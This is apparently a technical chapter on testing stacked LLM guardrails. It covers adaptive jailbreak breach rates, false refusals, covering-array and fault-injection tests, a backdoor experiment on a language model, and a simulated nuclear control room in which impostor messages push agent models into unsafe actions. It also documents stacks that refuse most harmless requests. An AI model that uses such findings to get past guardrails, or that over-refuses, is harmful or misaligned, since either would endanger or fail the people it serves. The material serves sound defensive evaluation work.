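Alotaibi and Ahmed compared composition estimates with an assembled stack. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses much more readily. Their main test set has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts. They ran the attacks in three replicates, each with different random choices.

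The table lists the stages in stack order, with results for Vicuna. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and adapted the attack to it.

| Stage | What it does | Breach rate alone | False refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *(no safeguard)* | | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 0.74 | 0.08 |
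| Middle probe | Reads the model's internal signals halfway through | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Early probe | Reads them at an earlier point | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Guard model | Classifies the request and the reply with a separate model | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Gives the model several altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 0.65 | 0.20 |

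Only the guard model stopped most attacks. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards left the breach rate about where it was with no safeguard. The attacks on defended systems started from prompts that the attack on the undefended model had already found, so figures slightly above 0.74 do not mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that earlier work had often confused:

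| Quantity | What the test holds fixed | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful goal. Each stage faces a prompt aimed at that stage | Can an attacker get the same kinds of help past both stages? |
| Shared failure | The prompt. Both stages receive the same text | Do both stages miss this particular prompt? |
| Breach rate of the assembled stack | Nothing. The attack adapts to the whole stack | How often does the stack fail? |

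In the correlation formula, a joint failure means that both stages miss the same prompt. Suppose the bank's pattern filter misses one version of a scam letter and its classifier misses a differently worded version. Neither version gets past both stages, but tests aimed at each stage separately would record a joint failure because each stage missed a scam letter.

Even the right correlation would not give the breach rate of the assembled stack, because some stages rewrite what later ones receive, and someone attacking the whole stack looks for prompts that get past every stage at once.

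### The control with no safeguard

Among the 15 pairs of stages without the guard model, correlations in shared vulnerability ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. An auditor might take a correlation of 0.6 to mean that two safeguards share a blind spot, and advise the operator to replace one.

To check this interpretation, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated separate runs of the attack against Vicuna with no safeguard. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Two runs of an attack therefore succeed on many of the same requests even without stages that could share a blind spot. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this control average, the largest by 0.026, which is small compared with the range of 0.094 among the three control correlations.

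Much of the agreement arises because some harmful answers are easier to get from Vicuna than others, so any two weak stages will tend to fail on the easy ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

Even with the control, the stages fail together, so a second stage adds less than multiplying their failure rates would predict. But the auditor has no evidence that this particular pair is the cause, so swapping one weak stage for another may not help.

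The control needs several runs. On Llama-2, three runs gave values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. With only the first two, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have used 0.504 and concluded that no pair exceeded the control. After the third run, they no longer had a basis for that conclusion.

### Stages that change nothing

To measure shared failure, they ran the same 800 attack prompts through every stage. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers every time. The anomaly check blocked seven prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard model 786.

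Running the undefended model on the same prompts reveals this, because adding a stage that does nothing gives results that correlate perfectly with the undefended model's. The comparison also catches stages that block often but prevent little. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, so an operator who judged the probe by its 64% block rate would greatly overrate it.

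### Attacking the assembled stack

Researchers have already publicly defeated guardrail pipelines by breaking their stages one after another. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack directly and compared the result with a composition estimate, which counts a request as a breach only if separate attacks on every stage succeeded.

| Stack around Vicuna | Composition estimate | Measured breach rate | Strongest stage alone |
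|---|---|---|---|
| All seven stages | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six stages, without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Anomaly check and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With the guard model present, there were too few breaches to distinguish the estimated breach rate from the measured one. In the other five stacks, the measured rate was higher than the estimate by more than chance would explain. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger stage alone. The six-stage stack improved on its strongest stage, but by less than half as much as estimated.

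Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the stages. Their control suggests a simpler cause for much of it. The attack has random elements, and the estimate requires several separate runs to succeed on the same request. Take two runs against Vicuna with no safeguards. Each succeeds 74% of the time and they correlate at 0.62, so the formula gives

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

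A stack with no stages would therefore have an estimated breach rate of 0.67 and a true rate of 0.74. This difference of 0.07 is about the same as those for the four pairs (0.067 to 0.087), and requiring six successful runs would widen it. The experiment gives good reason to distrust estimates built from separate attacks, but it is weak evidence that these stages interfered with each other.

### Refusals that no stage produces alone

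The results on harmless prompts are better evidence of interaction because they don't depend on an attack finding failures, and the rates were identical in all three replicates. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the 100 matched prompts and 400 more from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| System | Refused, matched prompts | Refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 0.08 | 0.16 |
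| Guard model alone | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Composition estimate for seven stages | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Seven stages if independent | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Seven stages, measured | 0.83 | 0.995 |

The estimate of 0.60 counts every matched prompt that at least one stage refused when tested alone. The assembled stack refused all of those and 23 more that no stage had refused by itself.

The 0.81 predicted by assuming the stages are independent is too high a benchmark. Each stage's rate includes the 8% that Vicuna refuses without any safeguard, so the calculation counts that 8% seven times. Counting it once gives about 0.68. The measured 0.83 is well above that, so the usual assumption that independence is nearly the worst case fails here. That assumption holds only when stages behave the same way together as they do alone.

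Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to two stages that change how the model answers instead of blocking anything. The priming prompt makes Vicuna more likely to refuse, and the aggregator takes a vote over altered copies of the request. An invented example shows how these could combine. Suppose Vicuna refuses an altered copy of some harmless question 30% of the time without the priming prompt and 60% of the time with it. A majority vote over five copies would lower the first refusal rate to 16% and raise the second to 68%.

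They add that the probes then read signals from a model whose behaviour has already changed. That fits poorly with the order they describe, in which the probes examine the original request before either of the other two stages acts. None of the four pairs they attacked combined the priming prompt with the aggregator, so the main part of their explanation is plausible but untested. An operator who saw a similar jump could test that part by running only those two stages on the 23 prompts.

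The guard model alone let through nine of 300 attacks and refused 26 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack let through seven attacks and refused 83 harmless prompts. The six extra stages therefore added 57 false refusals, while the reduction in successful attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing only the guard model from the full stack raised the breach rate from 0.02 to 0.57 and lowered the false refusal rate from 0.83 to 0.82.

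### The same stack around Llama-2

Llama-2 was harder to attack, which made its results less informative. With no safeguards, 14.7% of attacks succeeded. The guard model alone let through 1.3%, and the seven stages together let through none of 300 attempts.

Without the guard model, the six stages had a breach rate of 0.063. The estimate of 0.013 was again too low, although the randomness of the attack affects this comparison as well. The priming prompt alone had a breach rate of 0.053, so the other five stages added no measurable benefit.

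The refusal figures don't show how the guardrails interact. Llama-2 refused half of the 100 matched harmless prompts without any safeguards. The assembled stack refused all of them, as well as all 400 OR-Bench prompts, and the estimated refusal rate was also 100%. Before such a study, an operator should check that the undefended model sometimes fails under attack and usually answers harmless prompts.

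### How far the results carry

Both models have about seven billion parameters and date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The tests used only single-message attacks and did not cover long conversations or tool use.

The stack was also tested in only one order, so the 0.57 and 0.83 may not hold for the same seven stages in a different order. Order can matter when stages rewrite the prompt. Luo and Han combined a defence that adds examples of refusals with one that adds a reminder to be safe, and the pair cut attack success by 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other.

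The false refusal rates come from prompts that people wrote or chose to resemble harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. They did not report how often the assembled stack refuses ordinary requests, but the rate is probably far below 83%.

The automated grader that decided which attacks had succeeded refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Treating those as safe would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points per safeguard, so Alotaibi and Ahmed passed them to a second grader. One of the two researchers also labelled 618 mostly difficult responses by hand and counted 494 breaches, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Using the hand labels raised breach rates by at most 6 points at any stage. Errors of that size are too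 small to explain the gap between 0.03 and 0.74, but they could explain small differences among the weaker stages.

The choice of attack affected the results more than the grading did. A second automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the main attack. It did worse against every other stage. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. A breach rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack used.

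### Smaller losses on newer models

Luo and Han obtained much better results on newer small models. They chose their combinations partly for preserving the quality of ordinary answers. They then measured refusals on 250 harmless prompts near the boundary of what a model should answer. The undefended models refused none of these prompts.

| Stack | Attack success cut by, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success cut by, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | False refusals on the two models |
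|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guardrails | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2%, 1.2% |
| Two input and two output guardrails | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0%, 7.2% |
| Two input guardrails, a safety reminder and three output guardrails | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6%, 8.0% |

A stack of several stages need not refuse most harmless requests near the boundary. The reductions in attack success are probably overstated, however, because Luo and Han chose attacks that worked against undefended models and did not adapt them to each stack. They also give no composition estimate for refusals of these harmless requests, so we cannot tell from the table how much the stages interfere.

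Moving from two guardrails to four increased false refusals at least sixfold on both Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. The added guardrails blocked a much larger share of the attacks that still succeeded with two on Gemini than on GPT-5.4-mini.

The two measures of side effects also rank the stacks differently. The stack with two guardrails refused the fewest borderline prompts, but it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 6.3% and 10.1% on the two models, compared with 1.9% and 2.5% for the stack with four. The smaller stack uses a different input classifier, which may explain its larger losses. If an operator tested only borderline prompts or only ordinary tasks, the choice of stack would depend on which they tested.

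### Crediting the right component

A breach rate can be low because the guardrails block requests or because the model itself refuses them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two with almost no extra work. A guardrail that blocks a request replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so they could count the blocks exactly in the saved responses and have a judge count the model's refusals among the rest.

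One experiment kept the guardrail and the models the same and varied what the guardrail read. The guardrail produced none of the refusals when the harmful content arrived in a form it could not read, and 41% to 45% when it read the text the attacker had sent. Its share of the refusals reached 99% when it read the plain request behind a disguised attack, which no guardrail in a real product receives. An evaluator can easily give the guardrail this plain request by accident, because some testing software stores only the original request and passes it to every stage.

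In another of their tests, a system whose guardrail could read the harmful content refused all 100 requests. A system whose guardrail could not read it still refused 91, but the model made all of those refusals. The totals are close even though only the first system's guardrail blocked any requests.

A stage's accuracy when run alone does not predict its contribution to the stack either, as with the BARBICAN arbitrator, which could change almost no outcomes. Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules that reduced the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but no stack of rules and three AI judges caught any more harmful actions as a result. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, yet for each trio of judges it caught two or three that the trio had missed.

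An evaluation should count escalations separately. One of Yang's judges often returned "review" instead of "block". Its miss rate was 1.4% if a review counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A bank whose reviewers answer on time can use the lower figure, but the higher one is more accurate if cases often time out and the stack then lets them through.

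### The minimum set of figures

An operator or auditor needs at least the following figures to judge a stack. The right-hand column gives them for Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven stages around Vicuna.

| Figure to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Breach rate of the assembled stack under an attack that adapts to it, with its uncertainty | 0.02 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.04) |
| False refusal rate of the assembled stack on each set of harmless requests | 0.83 on matched prompts, 0.995 on OR-Bench |
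| Both rates for the model without guardrails | 0.74 breached; 0.08 and 0.16 refused |
| Both rates for the best single stage | 0.03 breached; 0.26 and 0.35 refused |
| Both rates with each stage removed in turn | Without the guard model: 0.57 breached, 0.82 of matched prompts refused |
| Source of the refusals | Of 83 matched prompts: 8 refused by Vicuna alone, 52 more by at least one stage tested alone, 23 only by the combination |
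| Both rates with escalations counted as blocked and as allowed | The same either way, because no stage escalates |
| Test conditions | Model versions, order, thresholds, attack methods, number of runs and method of grading |

The harmless requests should include a large sample of the product's ordinary traffic. If the stack wrongly refuses about one request in a thousand, a test with 100 prompts will usually find no false refusals. Measuring that rate to within half its value takes about 15,000 requests.

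## Designing tests that expose interactions

The breach rate and false refusal rate of an assembled stack measure how often it fails, but they don't identify which combination of stages is responsible. To find that out, the bank has to test the combinations themselves. It should start with the tests that take the least work, which don't require anyone to decide whether a message is harmful.

### Properties that need no labelled answers

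*Our Research Program*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that software testers normally compare a program's output with an expected output, called an oracle. For a guardrail stack, the oracle is usually a person's label marking each message as harmful or legitimate. Labelling is slow, and the labels are open to dispute. The bank can avoid labelling by running the same messages through two versions of the stack whose outcomes must be related in a known way. Ten thousand ordinary messages from the log are enough for this.

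Start with adding a stage. If $A(S)$ is the set of messages that stack $S$ allows, and $g$ is a new stage that can only block, then

$$A(S+g) \subseteq A(S)$$

The new stage may cause more refusals, but it must never release a message that the old stack stopped. This holds if any block is final, $g$ leaves the text and the shared state alone, and the other stages still finish their work. Each assumption can fail in practice:

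- The combining code averages scores. Two classifiers return 0.90 and 0.75, an average of 0.825, and the bank blocks the message. A third classifier returns 0.10, the average falls to 0.58, and the message goes through.
- All input checks share a limit of 300 milliseconds, and the input classifier fails open when time runs out. A new 200-millisecond check leaves too little time for the classifier to read long messages.
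- The new stage blocks a fraudster's first three messages before they reach the session counter. The fourth message doesn't match the new stage, and the counter treats it as the first.

The bank also has to replay whole conversations, because single messages will not reveal the last fault. For agents, the property applies only to individual decisions, because a block can change what the agent tries next.

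By the earlier proof, swapping two read-only stages must not change the outcome either, provided neither reads anything the other writes. The pattern filter that adds to a running score fails this test. The bank refuses the customer with the stolen card when the filter runs first, but answers her when the input classifier runs first, because her score is then 0.55 when the classifier decides. The difference shows that the filter, which looks read-only, writes shared state.

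If a redactor's output depends only on the text, with no random placeholders, redacting a message twice must give the same result as redacting it once. A redactor that tidies the spacing only after looking for account numbers would fail this test, because a second run would replace a number that the first had missed. The bank should also run all its rewriting stages as a group, then run the group again on the output and check that nothing changes.

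Classifiers can return slightly different scores for the same text, which would look like a violation. Running the unchanged stack twice gives the bank a baseline, and only differences beyond it count as violations. Passing these tests is still weak evidence of safety, because a stack that refuses everyone, or one whose stages do nothing, also satisfies all three properties.

### Six tests for every pair of settings

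The bank's stack has grown to ten parts that staff can switch on or off: the normaliser (A), pattern filter (B), redactor (C), check for leftover account numbers (D), input classifier (E), step that puts account numbers back (F), output classifier (G), human review (H), session counter (I) and verdict cache (J). That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ configurations, but six are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two parts. In the table, 1 means on.

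| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The construction comes from *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). Test 1 turns every part off. Each part is then on in exactly three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, which is enough to give each of up to ten parts a different set. Any two parts are both off in test 1, and they are both on in at least one other test because two sets of three chosen from five must overlap. Because the two sets differ, each part is also on at least once while the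 other is off.

A table like this is a covering array. Its strength is $t$ if every set of $t$ columns contains all possible combinations of settings. For ten switches, strength 3 takes 12 tests and strength 4 takes 24. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of switches, and the same construction covers every pair among 126 switches in ten tests. SageMath has a function for the pairwise case, documented in *Covering arrays* (2022), and NIST's free ACTS tool generates arrays up to strength 6.

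Parts with more than two settings need more tests. If several thresholds each have $v$ possible values, covering every combination of values for every set of $t$ thresholds takes at least $v^t$ tests. With three values per threshold, covering the pairs takes at least nine tests.

If the bank's step for restoring account numbers expects a list from the redactor even when the redactor is off, test 5 would catch the resulting crash. A missing result, the same kind of fault, was behind Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025. An engineer can recognise a crash, a missing log entry or a leftover account number without labels.

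None of the six tests has everything on, so the bank should add its production configuration as a seventh. It also has to watch for masking: the array guarantees that each pair of settings occurs, but if the pattern filter blocks the test message, the test doesn't show how the later stages would have behaved. Each configuration therefore needs many messages, including some that the early stages ignore. If a fault affects 1% of suitable messages, testing about 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

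### How many factors real failures involve

Testing pairs makes sense only if most failures need no more than two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In an open-source browser and web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

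Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) knew of no failure that needed seven factors to interact. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, because testing only pairs misses too many failures. In an earlier study of planning software for a NASA spacecraft, pairwise tests found over 80% of two classes of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

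Cloudflare's December outage fits the rule, but pairwise tests could easily have missed it. It happened only when a killswitch, a rule with the action "execute", the older proxy and the managed rule set were combined. A covering array guarantees a test with all four only if its strength is at least 4.

The evidence probably overrepresents simple failures. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions involved, and engineers find it easier to explain a failure they can reproduce. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff suggest in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that bugs which are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limit their conclusion to software whose inputs have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A guardrail stack with session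 counters meets neither requirement.

Learned classifiers are harder to test this way because the tester has to decide what counts as a factor. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses the dimensions of a model's input and output as factors, such as a drone's ground speed and GPS reading, and divides continuous ones into a limited set of values. A customer's letter can't be reduced to a short list of factors like this, because a classifier's score for it can depend on hundreds of words at once, and two letters in the same category can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

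*TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used covering arrays in deep learning to vary test inputs, rather than to predict how interactions change a model's behaviour. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends adding random tests, because a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers. The bank could reasonably use covering arrays for the switches and a large random sample of real messages for the text.

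### When every pair works and three together fail

Suppose three stages each add 0.3 to a running score when a message contains the word "stolen", and the bank blocks at 0.8. Every test of two stages passes because the score reaches only 0.6, but all three together bring it to 0.9, and the bank refuses the customer. If each stage added only 0.1, a refusal would require eight stages, which is beyond NIST's recommended range, but testing the production configuration would reveal the fault immediately.

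Such cases also occur in experiments. In the 18 unsafe triples of agent updates mentioned in the introduction, every pair was safe. Most other research on conflicting protections is about methods that change a model or its training. These are not guardrails in the sense used here, but the research is still relevant to how far pairwise checks can be trusted.

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) paired each of two training methods with each of three ways to prove who owns a model or its data. One training method protects privacy by limiting how much the model can learn from any one record, and the other makes the model resist slightly altered inputs. Szyller and Asokan trained over 1,000 image classifiers, repeated each pairing ten times, and found that three of the six pairings conflicted. One conflict was between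 private training and watermarking, in which the owner teaches the model to label a set of odd images in a particular way. The model gave those labels to 97% to 99% of the images with watermarking alone, but to 12% to 36% when private training was added. They left tests of three protections at once to later work because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, a method for predicting conflicts without training anything. It checks for two causes. A later defence may undo an earlier one's changes, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, as private training does to the watermark. Def\Con predicted 27 of 30 new pairs correctly, while a simpler rule that approves any two defences applied at different points in the process got 18 right.

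Def\Con's 27 correct results out of 30 overstate how well it finds conflicts. It approved all 22 pairs that worked together but caught only five of the eight that conflicted. Adjusting the settings later removed one of the three conflicts it had missed.

Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences pair by pair, and Duddu and colleagues argue that nothing is lost by doing so. Their experiments can't settle this, because they never measured how often a triple fails after all its pairs have passed. They report six triples, all chosen because the method predicted they would work, and conclude that effective triples exist. Even if the six had been a random sample and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. The argument also assumes that every conflict has one of the two causes, but the conflict involving the running score has neither.

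A single result for a pair can also mislead. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring how a defence affects risks it was not designed for. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model, using altered training examples that taught it to misclassify any text containing a certain trigger. They then tested whether private training, which is meant for a different risk, also weakened the backdoor.

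| Altered examples, out of 67,349 | Backdoor works, ordinary training | Backdoor works, private training |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

A tester could conclude that private training is an excellent defence against backdoors or that it is useless, depending on whether they tested only the first row or only the last. The figures are for the stricter of two privacy settings. The bank should likewise repeat its pairwise tests at several thresholds and with both short and long conversations.

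### Changing the order

Switching stages on and off doesn't test their order. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* describes a second kind of array that does, the sequence covering array, in which any $t$ events occur in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. Two tests are always enough to cover every pair of stages in both orders: one runs all the stages in any chosen order, and the other runs them in reverse.

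Interactions among three stages can require more than two test orders. Suppose stage C blocks only if A and B have both left a warning. In the order A, C, B and its reverse B, C, A, stage C always runs after exactly one of them, so the tests never reach the case where C could block. Ten stages can run in 3,628,800 orders, but NIST's arrays cover every order of any three stages with 14 of them and every order of any four with 72.

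The output classifier can only run after the model replies, so the bank can't reverse its whole stack. But its five input stages can run in 120 orders, and eight tests are enough to cover every relative order of any three stages. The bank already knows some orders are wrong, such as redacting before the pattern filter. The tests would show which other positions matter, and a start-up check could then reject any configuration that puts those stages in the wrong order.

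*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of combinatorial sequence testing on a confidential system in which staff connected five devices to a laptop by hand. The system's eight steps could be arranged in 40,320 orders, about 7,000 of them valid and distinct. The team left out the step of starting the laptop and used a ready-made array of 12 tests for the other seven. Six of the tests were impossible because they ran a scan before opening the application. Where those two steps were adjacent, the team swapped them, and it replaced the other impossible tests with several valid variants. The tests found several errors that no pair of steps could explain, so testing only one order and its reverse would have missed them. The paper doesn't give the number of errors, and one system is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

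The order of events within a conversation also matters. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker point out in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* that finding a fault often depends on the order of the inputs that put a system into a certain state. The bank's tests could vary the order of events such as a reviewer approving a letter, the customer editing it, the fraud team updating its list and the stack retrying a request. If the customer edits the letter after it is approved, the approval must lapse, and a test can check this only if the edit comes after the approval.

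### Injecting faults

Next the bank should inject faults, starting from the production configuration. The engineers should write down the expected outcome of each fault beforehand, or they will be tempted to accept whatever happens. The expected outcomes here follow the error settings and the register of shared fields from earlier sections.

| Injected fault | Expected outcome | Mistake it can reveal |
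|---|---|---|
| The input classifier times out on every message | Messages continue while the output classifier is running, and the log records an error | The log records "allow" |
| The input classifier times out on one message only | The stack blocks that message | The stack treats a message that may be causing the failure as part of an outage |
| Both classifiers time out | The stack blocks the message and the customer gets the bank's phone number | Each classifier fails open because the other is supposed to be working |
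| The input score is missing | The combining code records "not computed" and follows the error policy | The code records 0, the safest possible score |
| A scam-list label predates the latest list | The stack discards the label and escalates any message with a placeholder | An account that the fraud team listed this morning passes as "not on the list" |
| The network delivers one message twice | The customer gets one reply, and the session total rises once | The stack counts the same words twice |

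Duplicate delivery can make the bank refuse a customer who wrote only once. A second copy of the stolen-card message would raise the session total to 0.825, as the follow-up question did earlier. Duplicates are easy to overlook because they look harmless. An identifier on each message prevents the mistaken refusal if a network retry keeps the old identifier and a new message gets a new one. The same identifier also stops the stack from sending an approved letter twice.

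Six faults make 15 pairs, and the bank should inject each pair in its own run. A covering array would need fewer runs, but it would put several faults into the same run, and a block caused by one could hide the effect of another. After every run, the engineers should check that the log contains the faults they meant to cause, because a normal reply doesn't show that the system can handle a timeout if the timeout never happened. The fault classes Zheng and Yang used for CONTINUITY are a useful source of further cases, especially for agents that make payments.

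### Testing the tests

Tests can pass for months because they never exercise the broken part. Structural coverage gives a rough check for this. For a list of firewall rules, it is the share of rules that at least one test packet triggers. Mutation testing is a stricter check that makes a small, deliberate change to the rules and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, the changed version, called a mutant, has survived, which means the tests would miss a real mistake of that kind.

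The five-rule firewall list from the section on ordering shows the difference. Four packets trigger every rule that can fire: three to destination 30, from sources 10, 35 and 65, and one to destination 38, from source 35. Coverage stops at four of the five rules because rule 4 is dead. If each rule's decision is reversed in turn, the same packets detect the change in rules 1, 2, 3 and 5, but no packet could detect it in rule 4.

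The four test packets miss an interaction between rules 1 and 2. Rule 1 denies sources 1–30, rule 2 accepts sources 20–60, and their destinations overlap. Swapping the rules lets in traffic from sources 20–30 that the firewall used to block, but all four packets still get the same decisions as before. No other swap of neighbouring rules changes any decision. A fifth packet, from source 25 to destination 30, would catch the swap of rules 1 and 2.

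To test a firewall, someone has to know which packets it should deny. NIST's guide to verifying access control policies, Special Publication 800-192, therefore treats a written policy as something to test separately from the software that enforces it.

The same method works on the bank's whole stack. An engineer introduces one fault at a time and checks that the intended test fails.

| Deliberate fault | Test that should fail |
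|---|---|
| "Any allow wins" replaces "any block wins" | Adding a stage that can only block |
| The pattern filter adds to the input classifier's score | Swapping the two stages |
| The redactor tidies the spacing after it has looked for account numbers | Redacting twice |
| The step that puts account numbers back needs the redactor | Test 5 of the covering array |
| An approval survives a later edit | Approving a letter and then editing it |
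| A missing score becomes 0 | Removing the input score |

A mutant may survive because the tests lack a message that exposes the change, as with the swapped firewall rules, or because the changed part has no effect on any outcome, as with rule 4. The same two explanations are possible when fixing a stage's verdict at a constant, as in the BARBICAN study, changes no test result. The engineer should therefore look for a message that produces different outcomes in the two versions before adding tests or removing the stage.

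## Retesting when the model or a stage is replaced

A stack that passes all these tests can still fail after a change that touches none of its guardrails. Suppose the bank moves its assistant to a newer model and changes nothing else. The old model always copied the placeholder "account 1" exactly, and the step that puts account numbers back searches for those words. The new model sometimes writes "your first account" instead, so the step finds nothing and customers receive letters without an account number. The new model also ends every reply with a sound warning about fraud, whose wording adds 0.3 to the output classifier's score. The score for the reply to the customer with the stolen card rises from 0.35 to 0.65, so the reply has to wait for human review.

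Both faults come from assumptions about the form of the model's output. Wang and colleagues' rule that one control's guarantee must support the next control's assumption also applies here, but nobody guarantees how a language model will phrase a reply.

### A simulated control room

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same guardrails protect different models equally well. They built a text simulation of a nuclear power plant control room run by five agents. A senior reactor operator has final command over a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a field operator, and a safety advisor reviews their decisions. In each run, the same language model plays all five roles.

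An attacker sends messages from outside, posing as a manager or a vendor, for example. An attack lasts up to ten turns, and after each turn the attacker receives a summary of what the message triggered. The simulator tracks six safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. If the plant loses any of them, the run ends and counts as a breach, so nobody has to judge whether text was harmful.

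A fixed rule always classifies each action by type, target and the state of the plant, and a simulated human console always has to approve the riskier ones. Lee and colleagues can add ten optional guardrails. The first nine include a check of the sender's signature, a two-person rule for high-impact actions and a lock that prevents anyone from suppressing certain alarms. The tenth turns on the full set.

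Messages pass through these stages in a fixed order that starts with the signature check. The alarm lock comes after the advisor's veto, so overruling the advisor cannot unlock a forbidden alarm. At start-up, the simulator rejects any configuration that is missing a stage another stage needs. For example, the two-person rule needs the stage that classifies actions. A check like this cannot detect that a new model writes differently from the old one.

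### Two models in eight settings

The main experiment varied three things: whether the plant was steady or leaking coolant, whether the optional guardrails were all on or all off, and whether the safety advisor was present. When present, the advisor could report but not veto. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each went through about 72 attack sessions in each of the eight combinations.

| Plant | Guardrails | Advisor | Breaches, GPT-5.4-mini | Breaches, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
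|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | None | Absent | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Steady | None | Present | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Steady | All | Absent | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Steady | All | Present | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Leaking | None | Absent | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Leaking | None | Present | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Leaking | All | Absent | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Leaking | All | Present | 29.2% | 33.3% |

Across all settings, the full stack lowered GPT-5.4-mini's breach rate from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 36.4% to 38.5%. The effects differed most with a steady plant and all the guardrails on, where adding the advisor cut GPT-5.4-mini's breach rate from 20.8% to 1.4% and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%.

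Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails act only on output they can classify, such as an action request or a citation of a procedure, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 put more of its harmful turns into free prose. They call this explanation plausible but give no count of such turns. They have more direct evidence about the advisor. In their logs, the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-based one rejected.

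The second explanation makes the result easier to understand. Changing the model also changed the advisor, so the two stacks did not contain the same stages. The bank would have the same problem if it used one hosted model both to write replies and to judge them, because a single update would replace both.

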